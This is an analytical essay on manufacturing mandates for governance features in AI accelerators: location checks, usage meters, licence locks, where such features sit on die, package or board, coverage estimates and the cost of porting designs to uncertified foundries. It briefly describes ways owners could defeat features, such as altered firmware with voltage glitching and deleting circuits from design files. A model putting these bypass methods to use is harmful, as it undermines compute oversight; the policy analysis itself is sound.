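# Coverage gaps when AI accelerators are made outside certified foundries and packagers

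## How an AI accelerator is made and what a manufacturing mandate would require

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built to run the arithmetic of AI training and use; Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known kinds. Some researchers propose that every accelerator be built with a governance feature, meaning circuitry or a component that lets an outside party verify, meter or limit what the chip does. A manufacturing mandate would legally require the companies that produce accelerators to include this feature. However, no single company makes an accelerator from start to finish, and the mandate would reach only companies that some government can compel or persuade. The share of the world's AI computing power that carries the feature would depend on which companies those are and on the step of production at which the requirement applies.

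### From design files to data centre

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example. It went on sale in 2022 and newer chips have long since overtaken it, but analysts still express large amounts of computing power in H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's engineers use design software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence to write the circuit as code and turn the code into a layout. The layout is a set of files that fixes the position of every shape on every layer of the chip. The H100's layout describes 80 billion transistors on about 800 square millimetres of silicon. AMD, Google and Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, also design their own accelerators. Any feature in the main silicon has to be included at the design stage, because nobody later in production could easily add working circuits to a layout without the designer's help.

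The layout is then transferred to masks, the patterned plates a lithography machine uses to print each layer on a silicon wafer. TSMC of Taiwan, which manufactures the H100's silicon, makes most of its advanced masks itself, while firms such as Photronics and Dai Nippon Printing sell masks to other companies. After roughly three months of processing, each wafer holds around sixty H100-sized logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes dies to other companies' designs. Its main rivals are Samsung, Intel and, in China, SMIC. Foundries name each generation of their chipmaking technology, or process node, in nanometres, and call the older nodes "mature".

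A mandate could forbid foundries to make accelerator dies that lack the governance circuit. Enforcing this would be new work for foundries, which today check an incoming layout for shapes their machines cannot print and don't need to know what the circuits do. To enforce the mandate, a foundry would need a reference copy of the governance circuit to look for in the layout, and some assurance that the rest of the chip depends on that circuit.

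Most data-centre accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory dies stacked beside the logic die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and a law could require them to supply only approved customers. Advanced packaging joins the logic die and the memory, side by side or in stacks, so that they work as one chip. TSMC packages Nvidia's H100 itself. Other designers use an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company), such as ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States or JCET of China. A packager could add a small security chip to the package or refuse dies that lack the feature.

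Chips are tested on the wafer and again after packaging. Testing matters to a mandate because it is a natural time to write an identity and secret keys permanently into each chip. Even a perfect governance circuit is useless to an inspector if nobody loaded or recorded its key.

Assemblers such as Foxconn and Wistron then mount the accelerators on boards, and Dell, Supermicro and others build the boards into servers. At this stage, a mandate could require a separate security component on the board. The data-centre operator is last in the chain and does no manufacturing, but could refuse to install chips that lack the mandated features.

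One company can carry out several of these steps. TSMC can take an H100 from masks to finished package, so its consent alone would cover a large part of the chain. For a Huawei Ascend, HiSilicon can design the chip, SMIC can fabricate it, and a Chinese packager can finish it, and none of them has agreed to a mandate.

### What the feature would do

Most designs start by giving each chip its own secret key. The chip signs its messages with this key, so an outsider can tell which chip sent them.

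The simplest example is a location check. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a version in which a server in a known place sends the chip a short signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of $t$ seconds puts the chip within $ct/2$ of the server, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so an owner cannot make it look nearer by tampering with the network. However, someone who copied the chip's key into another machine near the server could make the chip appear to be there.

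The industry has disagreed, at least in public, about whether this is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account. But according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Tracking is therefore probably feasible when the customer cooperates, but harder when the owner wants to deceive the tool.

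A usage meter counts the operations a chip performs. The EU AI Act, for instance, places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so a run of that size needs at least $10^{10}$ chip-seconds, or ten thousand H100s for eleven or twelve days. An inspector who adds up the meter readings will detect the run only if most of those chips have meters. If half of them don't, the total will be half the true figure and fall below the threshold.

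Meters are also less developed than location checks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of twenty proposed hardware mechanisms and placed on-chip metering among those that still lack working prototypes. The H100 has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that must withstand a determined opponent.

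The third example, a licence lock, limits a chip's use as well as metering it. Under what CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip needs a valid licence to run, uses it up as it works, and then slows down or stops. At the H100's peak speed, a licence for $10^{21}$ operations would last about eleven and a half days. Nvidia opposes any such control. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company's view that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", since these would give hackers a way in. This objection is partly wrong, because a licence lock need not be secret, and CNAS notes that some chip firms already sell operating licences that let them switch features off remotely. But the security risk is real. Anyone who stole the key that signs the licences could unlock every chip, and anyone who blocked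 new licences could stop them all.

### What certifying a maker would involve

A certified maker is a foundry, packager or board assembler that has accepted the mandate and its checks. No government runs such a scheme for accelerators, so the requirements here are inferred from the production chain and are partly guesswork. Inspectors would have to compare each accelerator layout with an approved design. They would also need samples of finished chips to test, a register of the keys that the test floor loads, and a count of the chips made.

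Counting working dies is hard because many dies on a wafer do not work. Suppose a foundry processes 10,000 wafers with sixty dies on each, reports that 70 percent of the 600,000 dies work, and accounts for those 420,000. If the true figure is 75 percent, another 30,000 good dies are unaccounted for, enough for three of the ten-thousand-chip clusters described above. (These numbers are invented, but the sizes are realistic.) Outsiders mostly don't know a foundry's yield, so certification would have to include access to its test records and scrap.

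Ansari argues that the right standard for these measures is to make tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, where inspectors rely on seals and records that show interference afterwards and do not expect to make it impossible.

Access to American and allied markets gives companies that sell there a strong reason to accept a mandate. CNAS suggests a milder inducement, exempting chips with approved features from new export restrictions. Neither offers much to Huawei or SMIC, because Washington already restricts both and they sell their AI chips mainly to Chinese customers.

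### Where the idea comes from, and whether any country has adopted it

The idea of a mandate comes partly from the enforcement of US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls, has no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Chips that reported their location would have revealed the move. In October 2023, BIS asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and said it might exempt such chips from its controls.

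The other origin is the literature on international agreements. Ansari surveys several proposals from it, including a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would rely on operation caps, offline licences and chip registries.

Export controls and treaties require a mandate to cover different chips. Enforcing export controls means tracking American-designed chips, which doesn't include a Huawei Ascend made in Shanghai. For a treaty, that Ascend matters as much as an Nvidia H100, because each side wants to know what all of the other's accelerators are doing. A mandate that covered every Nvidia chip but no Huawei chip could therefore be enough for export controls but inadequate for a treaty.

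No country appears to have a manufacturing mandate in force as of early December 2026. The closest candidate is the US Chip Security Act, which would oblige the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent to other countries be tracked or regularly inventoried. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but Congress has yet to pass that bill. Even if passed, the act would not amount to a manufacturing mandate, because factories might not have to change anything. The March committee text, quoted by Rehman in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), applies to chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries, and it allows periodic audits at the buyer's site as a security mechanism. Nvidia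 said on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, but that condition does not bind other chipmakers.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant AI computing power that carries a working governance feature:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{computing power of relevant accelerators with a working feature}}{\text{computing power of all relevant accelerators}}$$

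The fraction uses computing power because a count of chips would give a slow accelerator the same weight as a fast one. Choosing the denominator is harder, because supporters and opponents of a mandate could each cite a correct figure that favours their side. For example, a world might have 10 million H100-equivalents installed, none of them equipped, when a mandate begins. In the first year, makers add 5 million more, 90 percent of them from certified makers. Coverage of new production is then 90 percent, but coverage of everything installed is 30 percent (4.5 million out of 15 million). If one country bought only uncertified chips that year, coverage of new chips there would be zero.

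The gap between new and installed chips would take years to close. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. Ansari also warns that chipmaking may become less concentrated over the same period, which would leave more of it with companies outside the mandate.

### Four ways for a chip to escape

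A relevant accelerator can lack a working feature because its maker is uncertified. The obvious example is an Ascend chip designed by HiSilicon, fabricated by SMIC and packaged by a Chinese firm. No company in this chain had made a promise to break, and stricter checks at TSMC would not solve the problem.

A chip can also escape the mandate by falling outside its legal definition. Any mandate has to specify which chips it covers, probably by speed among other things. A certified foundry could then lawfully make unequipped chips just below the threshold, and a buyer could compensate by using more of them.

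When only one of the two firms is certified, coverage depends on where the mandate places the feature. A customer might have a logic die made at a certified foundry and then send it to an uncertified packager. If the feature belongs in the package, the die leaves the certified part of the chain before anyone is due to add it. If the feature is on the die and its key was loaded at wafer test, the chip is still covered. When the foundry is uncertified and the packager is certified, the packager can add a feature to the package, but a rule that applied only to foundries would miss the chip.

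Finally, someone can remove or disable the feature. The owner of a finished chip might rewrite its firmware, extract its key or bypass a component on the board. CNAS concedes that commercial security hardware generally does not have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the device, and would need considerable hardening to do so. A designer could also delete the feature from the layout and have an uncertified foundry make the chip, if one is able to.

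Smuggling does not belong on this list because a smuggled accelerator remains covered if its location check, which is meant to detect smuggling, still works.

### What evidence there is

Nobody can measure coverage yet, because no accelerator has a feature that was added to comply with a manufacturing mandate. The 100,000 GPUs enrolled in Fleet Intelligence may be the closest published figure to a count of covered accelerators. They are a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia sells in a year, they all come from that one company, and customers enrolled them after purchase.

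The existing evidence concerns the parts of the fraction. Engineering analysis and laboratory attacks help assess whether a feature would keep working when someone tries to defeat it. Legal texts determine which chips belong in the denominator, and production estimates and trade reporting give a rough idea of how many there are. Measurements of large systems show how much useful work a buyer can get from many weak chips. The record of BIS's lists of approved chip designers and packagers, on which foundries rely, provides a real example of sorting companies in the production chain into trusted and untrusted, though for export licensing. Detection studies and the history of nuclear inspection provide evidence about the chance of finding an undeclared plant, though nuclear inspection concerns a different technology.

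Production estimates are also least certain for Huawei's Ascend chips, which a mandate would be most likely to miss. Huawei and SMIC don't publish how many they make, whereas Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, and analysts can use that to estimate the number of chips.

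## Placing the feature on the logic die, in the package or on the board

Most proposals for where to put a governance feature come from design papers, and nobody has built most of the hardware they describe. Ansari rates off-switches on the die, sealed compliance processors and on-chip meters all as plausible but without a working prototype. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that many verification technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

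A design paper can show that a circuit is small enough to fit, that its cryptography is sound in theory, and which companies would have to help. But somebody would have to fabricate chips to find out how often a faulty circuit locks out an honest customer, or whether the designers missed a way to bypass it. Coverage depends especially on the cost of defeating the feature on each additional chip after an attacker has worked out how to defeat it on one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) finds this cost difficult to estimate even for the best tamper-resistant products already on sale.

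### On the die: thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a licence lock made of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered among the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data packets left or right, but only while some of its usage allowance remains.

The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to the licence issuer. The issuer signs the number with a private key and sends back the signature. The block checks the signature using a public key built into its wiring and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to the allowance. Each operation uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless.

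An owner can't reuse an old licence, because the block will have generated a new number. Scanning the chip doesn't help an owner forge a licence, because the chip holds only the public key. The issuer can turn a chip off by no longer signing licences for it, without having to send an "off" signal that might not reach a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

The circuit that checks signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or a little under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. For 10,000 blocks this gives

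$$10{,}000 \times 40{,}000 = 4 \times 10^{8}\ \text{transistors},$$

which is 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks the budget for each block is too tight, because smartcards and payment terminals need a good deal of extra circuitry to resist attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage. That seems right, but it doesn't do much damage to the argument about area. Blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5 percent of the transistors. The added design work is probably a bigger problem, and Petrie accepts that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout.

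The design uses many blocks so that an attacker has to defeat most of them, on every chip, without damaging the logic next to them. Laboratories can edit finished circuits with a focused ion beam, but the common gallium version is too coarse for the smallest features on an advanced chip, and each chip would need thousands of edits. Petrie aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so slowly unlocking a handful would not defeat the design.

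Redundancy doesn't help if some of the arithmetic units have no block in their path, because the owner can write software that uses only those units. Petrie proposes that auditors check the whole layout for this. Redundancy also doesn't protect against a stolen signing key, so Petrie suggests splitting the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Putting the feature on the logic die requires the chip designer's active help and a foundry that prints the approved layout and lets inspectors take apart a sample of its chips. Nobody can add circuit blocks to a finished die, so the mandate misses any chip from an uncertified foundry.

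Some cheaper options use circuits already on the die. Ansari describes a proposal to add logic that compares the H100's performance counters with a licensed maximum. Ansari would accept this for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, but wants a sealed processor for international verification. Another option changes only the firmware, the low-level code stored on the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) argues that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they can check that firmware is genuine, reject older versions and store data securely. Public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three.

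Firmware is therefore the only die-level option that could extend to chips already in use. Nvidia would have to sign the new code, and an owner who never installed it would keep an unlocked chip. Firmware is also easier to attack than dedicated circuits. Petrie and Aarne describe loading altered firmware and disturbing the chip's voltage exactly when it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes.

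### In the package: a separate processor and a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It has a guarantee processor, which checks whether the accelerator is being used according to a set of rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from tampering. The processor could go on the logic die, on the board, or in the package as a chiplet, a small separate die mounted near the logic die. The enclosure could surround anything from one chip to a whole rack.

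In the strongest version, all data going in or out of the accelerator passes through an "interlock", a component that the guarantee processor can read or control. The processor could then count the data, record it, or encrypt it so that only approved accelerators can read it. An inspector wouldn't need to trust the accelerator's internal workings, or even know much about them, which is an advantage over Petrie's blocks if the designer won't disclose the accelerator's layout.

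The cost depends on which data the interlock handles. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting a byte takes about 75 operations, and they compare the total with the $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations an H100 can perform per second. For the 900 gigabytes per second that can travel between neighbouring GPUs, this gives

$$\frac{900 \times 10^{9} \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3\%$$

of the chip's computing power. Traffic to the wider network would take only about 0.5 percent, while traffic to and from the HBM would take 11 percent. So an interlock that sees more of the work also costs more to run. These figures cover encryption alone, and Ansari notes that nobody has published the full performance cost of routing everything through a guarantee processor.

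The enclosure could be tamper-evident, or it could be tamper-responsive, so that an attack disables the accelerator. For instance, a mesh of fine wires could detect a breach and trigger capacitors that send a destructive voltage into the chip. Such an enclosure is difficult to make because it has to let out the accelerator's heat, which can reach 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for this kind of hardware. All four are for sale and no successful attack on them is publicly known, but they expect that a state could probably get into the best current enclosures.

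Researchers have taken a related package-level idea somewhat closer to a real chip. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, put security circuits into the interposer, the slab that sits under the dies in a package and carries data between them. They produced a detailed physical layout using commercial Arm components and tested the design against several kinds of attack. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020) extends the idea to several processors sharing memory. The system's vendor could buy untrusted dies, have a trusted foundry make only the interposer, and leave assembly to an in-house or certified packager. Security in the package therefore doesn't strictly require a trusted logic die. But these layouts were for much smaller systems than an H100, which moves about 3 terabytes per second between its logic die and its memory.

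A package-level mandate needs a certified packager and a trusted source for the guarantee processor or interposer, but it doesn't need the foundry to take part. The accelerator's designer also has to share details of the connections. Petrie and Aarne expect to need substantial help from the manufacturer for anything in the original hardware.

The main weakness of placing the feature in the package is that the logic die is complete before the packager adds the feature. Someone who diverts dies on the way to the packager has working accelerator silicon with no feature to remove. Petrie and Aarne make the same point in favour of the die, arguing that if one mask prints both the guarantee processor and the accelerator, nobody can divert the accelerator before the processor is added. After packaging, the feature is fairly hard to remove, because separating bonded dies risks destroying them. The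 same risk makes it impractical to add a chiplet to accelerators already in use. Someone could seal those accelerators in an enclosure with an external guarantee processor, but this is a board-level or server-level retrofit.

### On the board: a security chip next to the accelerator

Server boards already have components that could do some of this work. Petrie and Aarne consider replacing the network interface controller, which sends data from a server to the rest of the cluster, or the control module that manages the server. Amazon already uses its own network controllers in the NVL72, Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, so replacing them is practical. The control module would be even easier to replace and matters less to performance, but it isn't on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

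A network controller can detect which servers are exchanging data and could limit how many of them work together. This is useful against a large training run, which has to pass huge amounts of data between servers, but less useful for metering work that stays inside one server. The accelerator would work just as well with an ordinary network controller, so an owner can avoid the limit by swapping one in, unless a seal or an inspector reveals the change.

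A board-level feature requires the cooperation of the board assembler, or of the server maker or data-centre owner if they install it later, but not of the foundry or packager. Board-level features can therefore be added to chips that are already in use, which Petrie and Aarne think could be especially important for countries that aren't allowed to buy Nvidia's newest generation. The chips most likely to lack the feature are those whose buyer takes them to an uncertified assembler. Finding such an assembler is easier than finding another foundry, because mounting finished chips on a board takes far less specialised equipment than making them.

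A designer could make the accelerator stop unless it regularly receives a signed message from the security chip, so that removing the security chip would be pointless. But the check has to be on the die, in circuits or firmware, so it needs the designer's help. It would not work on an Ascend chip unless Huawei agreed to include it.

### Whether a firmly attached feature is also a trustworthy one

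The die is probably the best place for a security feature that must withstand attacks by the chip's owner. Baker and colleagues say on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they also list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for such features. A Chinese inspector who receives a signed reading from an Nvidia chip has to trust that an American company did not design its proprietary circuits to give false readings, and an American inspector would have the same worry about a Huawei chip. A separate device can be small and simple, and both sides can examine it before anyone installs it.

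Ansari's analysis of attackers supports the same conclusion. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging a more serious threat than edits to individual chips, because it would spread through a whole production run, while even a state would struggle to edit thousands of chips one by one.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if they gave different results. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent. The arrangement would be much harder to achieve if the guarantee circuits were scattered through a die that only one bloc designs and makes.

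They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a batch contains $n$ compromised devices and inspectors sample a fraction $p$, the chance of picking at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$, this probability is 63 percent for 1,000 compromised devices and more than 99.99 percent for 10,000. Sampling is therefore likely to detect large-scale cheating, provided the tests can recognise a compromised device. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection between design and manufacture, so sampling would have to be one check among several. Sampling is also possible only at factories that let inspectors in.

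### How long each option would take

The estimates run from under a year to almost eight, partly because they measure different things. Petrie estimates that firmware could be ready within a year, assuming the chip already has the necessary security features. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Neither figure includes the time to install the feature on millions of accelerators.

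Ansari cites a range of 18 months to 4 years for on-chip mechanisms, taken from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). That range covers hardening a security module for data-centre chips, which already have some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne try to include the time it takes for older chips to become obsolete. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading designs, which they call a rough estimate, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the accelerator's manufacturer begins serious work.

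The second part of the total is easier to check. Petrie cites an estimate that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that continues, every new chip has the feature, and no old chip retires, then after $t$ months the equipped share of the stock is

$$1 - 2^{-t/10}.$$

This passes 90 percent after 33 months, or about 2.8 years, which agrees well with Petrie and Aarne's lower figure. With a doubling time of twenty months, it would take five and a half years. The calculation also assumes that everyone keeps buying new chips from certified makers. In a country that can't or won't buy them, the old stock matters for much longer.

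Board-level retrofits are therefore the most likely way to cover much of the installed stock soon. Firmware is a cheaper stopgap where the designer will sign it. Circuits on the die would take longest and would mainly benefit later generations of chips.

### Which production routes each stage reaches

For new chips, coverage from a mandate at stage $s$ is a sum over production routes:

$$C_s = \sum_r w_r \, m_{r,s} \, k_s$$

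Here $w_r$ is the share of new computing power that comes through route $r$, $m_{r,s}$ is 1 if the maker at stage $s$ of that route is certified and 0 otherwise, and $k_s$ is the share of features that stay in place and working. In reality $k$ would also vary by route, since some owners have more reason than others to remove the feature.

The table applies this formula to five routes. All the percentages are invented to show how it works. The assumptions are that TSMC is certified, that Chinese foundries and packagers are not, and that certified firms assemble the boards for both TSMC routes. The small chips in the last row come from uncertified makers, but a certified firm joins them on a board.

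| Production route | Share of new computing power | Die | Package | Board |
|---|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| TSMC die, TSMC package | 70% | yes | yes | yes |
| TSMC die, uncertified packager | 5% | yes | no | yes |
| SMIC die with Korean HBM | 10% | no | no | no |
| All-Chinese chip | 10% | no | no | no |
| Many small chips joined on a board | 5% | no | no | yes |
| Total reached | | 75% | 70% | 80% |
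| Features that stay in place | | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| Coverage | | 71% | 60% | 48% |

Placing the feature at a later production stage does not always cover more chips. Coverage depends on who is certified at each stage and how easily a buyer can go to somebody else. A certified assembler can add the feature to a chip from anywhere, and in this example placing it on the board covers the most chips. But placing it in the package covers fewer than placing it on the die, because some TSMC dies go to an uncertified packager. US export rules already try to control this hand-over with lists of approved firms.

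The board's lead is also fragile. If the buyers in the second and fifth rows switch to uncertified assemblers, the board's reach falls from 80 to 70 percent. If instead the SMIC dies with Korean memory went to a certified packager, perhaps because the memory makers insisted on it, the package's reach would rise to 80 percent, matching the board's.

The other half of the expectation, that features added at later stages are easier to separate from the accelerator, holds up better. I would narrow it to say that a feature is easier to separate when the accelerator is already a complete, working product without it. A board-level chip that the die depends on could be as hard to bypass as a circuit on the die.

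With these numbers, the board's extra reach doesn't make up for its weaker attachment. To match the die's 71 percent coverage, 89 percent of board-level features would have to stay in place, instead of 60 percent. Whether that is realistic depends mostly on inspections. The share might be higher for network controllers that inspectors check every month, and much lower for those in a data centre that nobody visits.

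### What requiring two stages would add

Suppose the mandate requires a feature on the die and another on the board, and that either one is enough for an inspector's purposes. Suppose also that they fail independently. On the two TSMC routes, both features fail on only $0.05 \times 0.40 = 2$ percent of the computing power, so

$$C = 0.75 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.765.$$

Coverage rises from 71 percent with the die alone to 76.5 percent. More than half of that gain comes from the small chips joined on boards, which the die-level rule missed, and the rest comes from having a backup. Requiring the feature on the die and in the package instead would give about 74 percent, because the package adds a backup for TSMC's own output but does not cover any new route.

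It is optimistic to assume that the two features fail independently. If both accept licences signed with the same key, stealing that key defeats both. An owner determined enough to break the lock on the die will probably also replace the network controller. If the board-level feature fails on every chip where the die-level feature has failed, the backup adds no coverage, and the total is about 74 percent.

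Coverage also depends on whether either feature is enough alone. A lock on the die counts operations, while a network controller monitors data moving between servers, and an inspector might need both to work out what a cluster was doing. Coverage would then include only chips on which both features work. Under the independence assumption this is $0.75 \times 0.95 \times 0.60$, or about 43 percent, which is lower than for either stage alone. Each feature in a two-stage rule should therefore be useful even when the other is missing.

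Placing the feature on the die, the package, the board or any combination of them would not cover the 20 percent of computing power that comes from SMIC's dies (third and fourth rows). CNAS argued in 2024 that only a few allied countries would need to coordinate. It was concerned with the most advanced chips, and those countries contain the supply chain for them, so the argument doesn't hold for a treaty that also counts Huawei's chips.

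Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that proposals for international agreements have covered new chip production less than the monitoring of known data centres. Only three of the eight proposals they compare include inspections of chip factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both factory inspections and a mandate for governance features in new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track. They consider this feasible because so few factories can make advanced chips, and they expect secret ones to remain impractical for the next few years. But their analysis is purely technical and leaves out sovereignty. SMIC's factories are not secret, yet inspectors could track or halt production there only if China agreed.

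## Removing the feature from a design and making the chip elsewhere

A governance circuit on the logic die is hard to remove from a finished chip. But the designer can delete it from the die's design files and send them to a foundry that hasn't accepted the mandate. If the feature sits in the package or on the board, it isn't in those files, so there is nothing to delete. How much this threatens coverage depends mainly on who has the files and how hard it is to make the same chip at another foundry.

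### Who holds the design files

The designer's code, known as RTL, is turned first into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into the finished layout (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, *The EDA Primer*, 2026). The designer sends only the layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

RTL is written for people to read and edit, so an engineer who has it can remove the governance circuit and rerun the later steps. Changing what the chip does is much harder with only the layout.

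The foundry doesn't need the RTL, so a customer it drops still has its design. The Korea Times (2023) reports that TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei's HiSilicon after the US government added Huawei to its Entity List of restricted companies in 2019. TSMC also suspended work for Biren, another Chinese designer, in 2022. Both designers could still take their files to another manufacturer.

Other companies hold files too. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL in most complex chips is original, with the rest licensed from firms such as Arm and Synopsys. Design houses such as Broadcom and Marvell also run tape-outs for the big cloud companies, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). The foundry has the whole layout, and Perez and Pagliarini (2020) warn in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* that a rogue employee could copy it.

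A certified foundry can check the layouts it prints, but not what else the designer does with the RTL. Even that check is incomplete, because confirming that a scanned chip layout matches the code it supposedly came from is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. A designer could therefore show inspectors one version of the code and tape out another, and the inspectors might not notice.

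### Willing designers, thieves and Huawei

A chip's designer is in the strongest position to remove the feature because it controls the design files. Asia Times, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese designers MetaX and Enflame submitted downgraded designs to TSMC in late 2023 to meet US export requirements. They changed their chips to comply, but a designer could use the same control to evade a mandate. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to try, since they would risk their access to TSMC for everything else they sell, but a Chinese designer with few customers abroad has less to lose.

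How hard this would be for a thief depends on what was stolen. Somebody with Nvidia's RTL, test programs and firmware could do much of what Nvidia can do. A thief with only the layout would have shapes drawn for one TSMC process, which another foundry can't print as they are. That thief would have to work out the circuit, find the feature in it, and then lay the chip out again without help from the engineers who designed it.

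Huawei designs its own chips, so it doesn't need to remove the feature from another company's design. It was already designing advanced chips before it lost access to TSMC. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors in late 2018, and both companies designed the chips in house for TSMC to make. Huawei has since moved production to SMIC, although some TSMC dies still reached it through another customer. TechInsights' *IC Cost and Price Model* identifies the Kirin X90, a Huawei laptop processor, as a product of SMIC's 7-nanometre process. Better protection for other companies' designs would not bring Huawei's own chips under the mandate.

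### What the move costs

Porting a design to another foundry starts with replacing the standard cells, the ready-made gates from which software assembles the chip. Each foundry has its own, and Wong and colleagues say replacing them causes more rework than any other step. The designer must then place and wire the new cells and recheck the timing. At 3 nanometres, Kundojjala and colleagues count more than 25,000 design rules and at least 20 to 30 combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature in which the chip must work. The designer also needs versions of the licensed blocks for the new process, and the vendors may not offer these for SMIC.

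Die size can be a bigger obstacle. A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and the H100 already takes up about 800. Nvidia's older A100, which TSMC makes on a 7-nanometre process, has 54 billion transistors on a die of similar size. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would need about 1,200 square millimetres, which is too large to print as one die. A foundry limited to that process would need a smaller design or one divided between two dies. Either would be a substantial redesign, and deleting the governance circuit would be a small part of the work.

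Published estimates of chip development costs vary a lot. International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy, put the cost of developing a reasonably complex 7-nanometre chip at around $300 million, about 40 percent of it for software, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer*. This is probably too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* compares IBS's 2014 and 2018 charts and finds that the estimate for 16- and 14-nanometre chips fell from about $310 million to $106 million. A similar reduction would bring the 7-nanometre estimate down to about $160 million.

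Most of the software should carry over if the new chip behaves like the old one. Taking 40 percent off both figures leaves roughly $100 million to $180 million. A port should cost less than that because the designer also reuses the architecture and most of the RTL, although a failed first attempt could use up the saving. The new masks are only a small part of the total. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts a mask set at more than $10 million for 7 nanometres and approaching $40 million for 3 nanometres.

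If porting the design cost $150 million, it would add $15,000 per chip in a run of 10,000 but only $300 per chip in a run of 500,000. The expense might deter a company that wants one cluster, but it wouldn't deter a government that wants a large supply of accelerators.

Delay is harder to avoid. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a chip at 7 nanometres or below takes 12 to 24 months to get from RTL to tape-out. Placing and wiring the gates takes 4 to 7 of those months, and verification takes 8 to 15. A port has to repeat the placing and wiring but only part of the verification, because the RTL is mostly unchanged. Wong and colleagues allow another 8 to 12 weeks for the first chips to arrive, so a port takes 6 to 10 months to reach that point, not counting any repeated verification. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a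 new version at the leading edge costs $50 million to $100 million and takes 6 to 12 months. A port could easily take a year or two.

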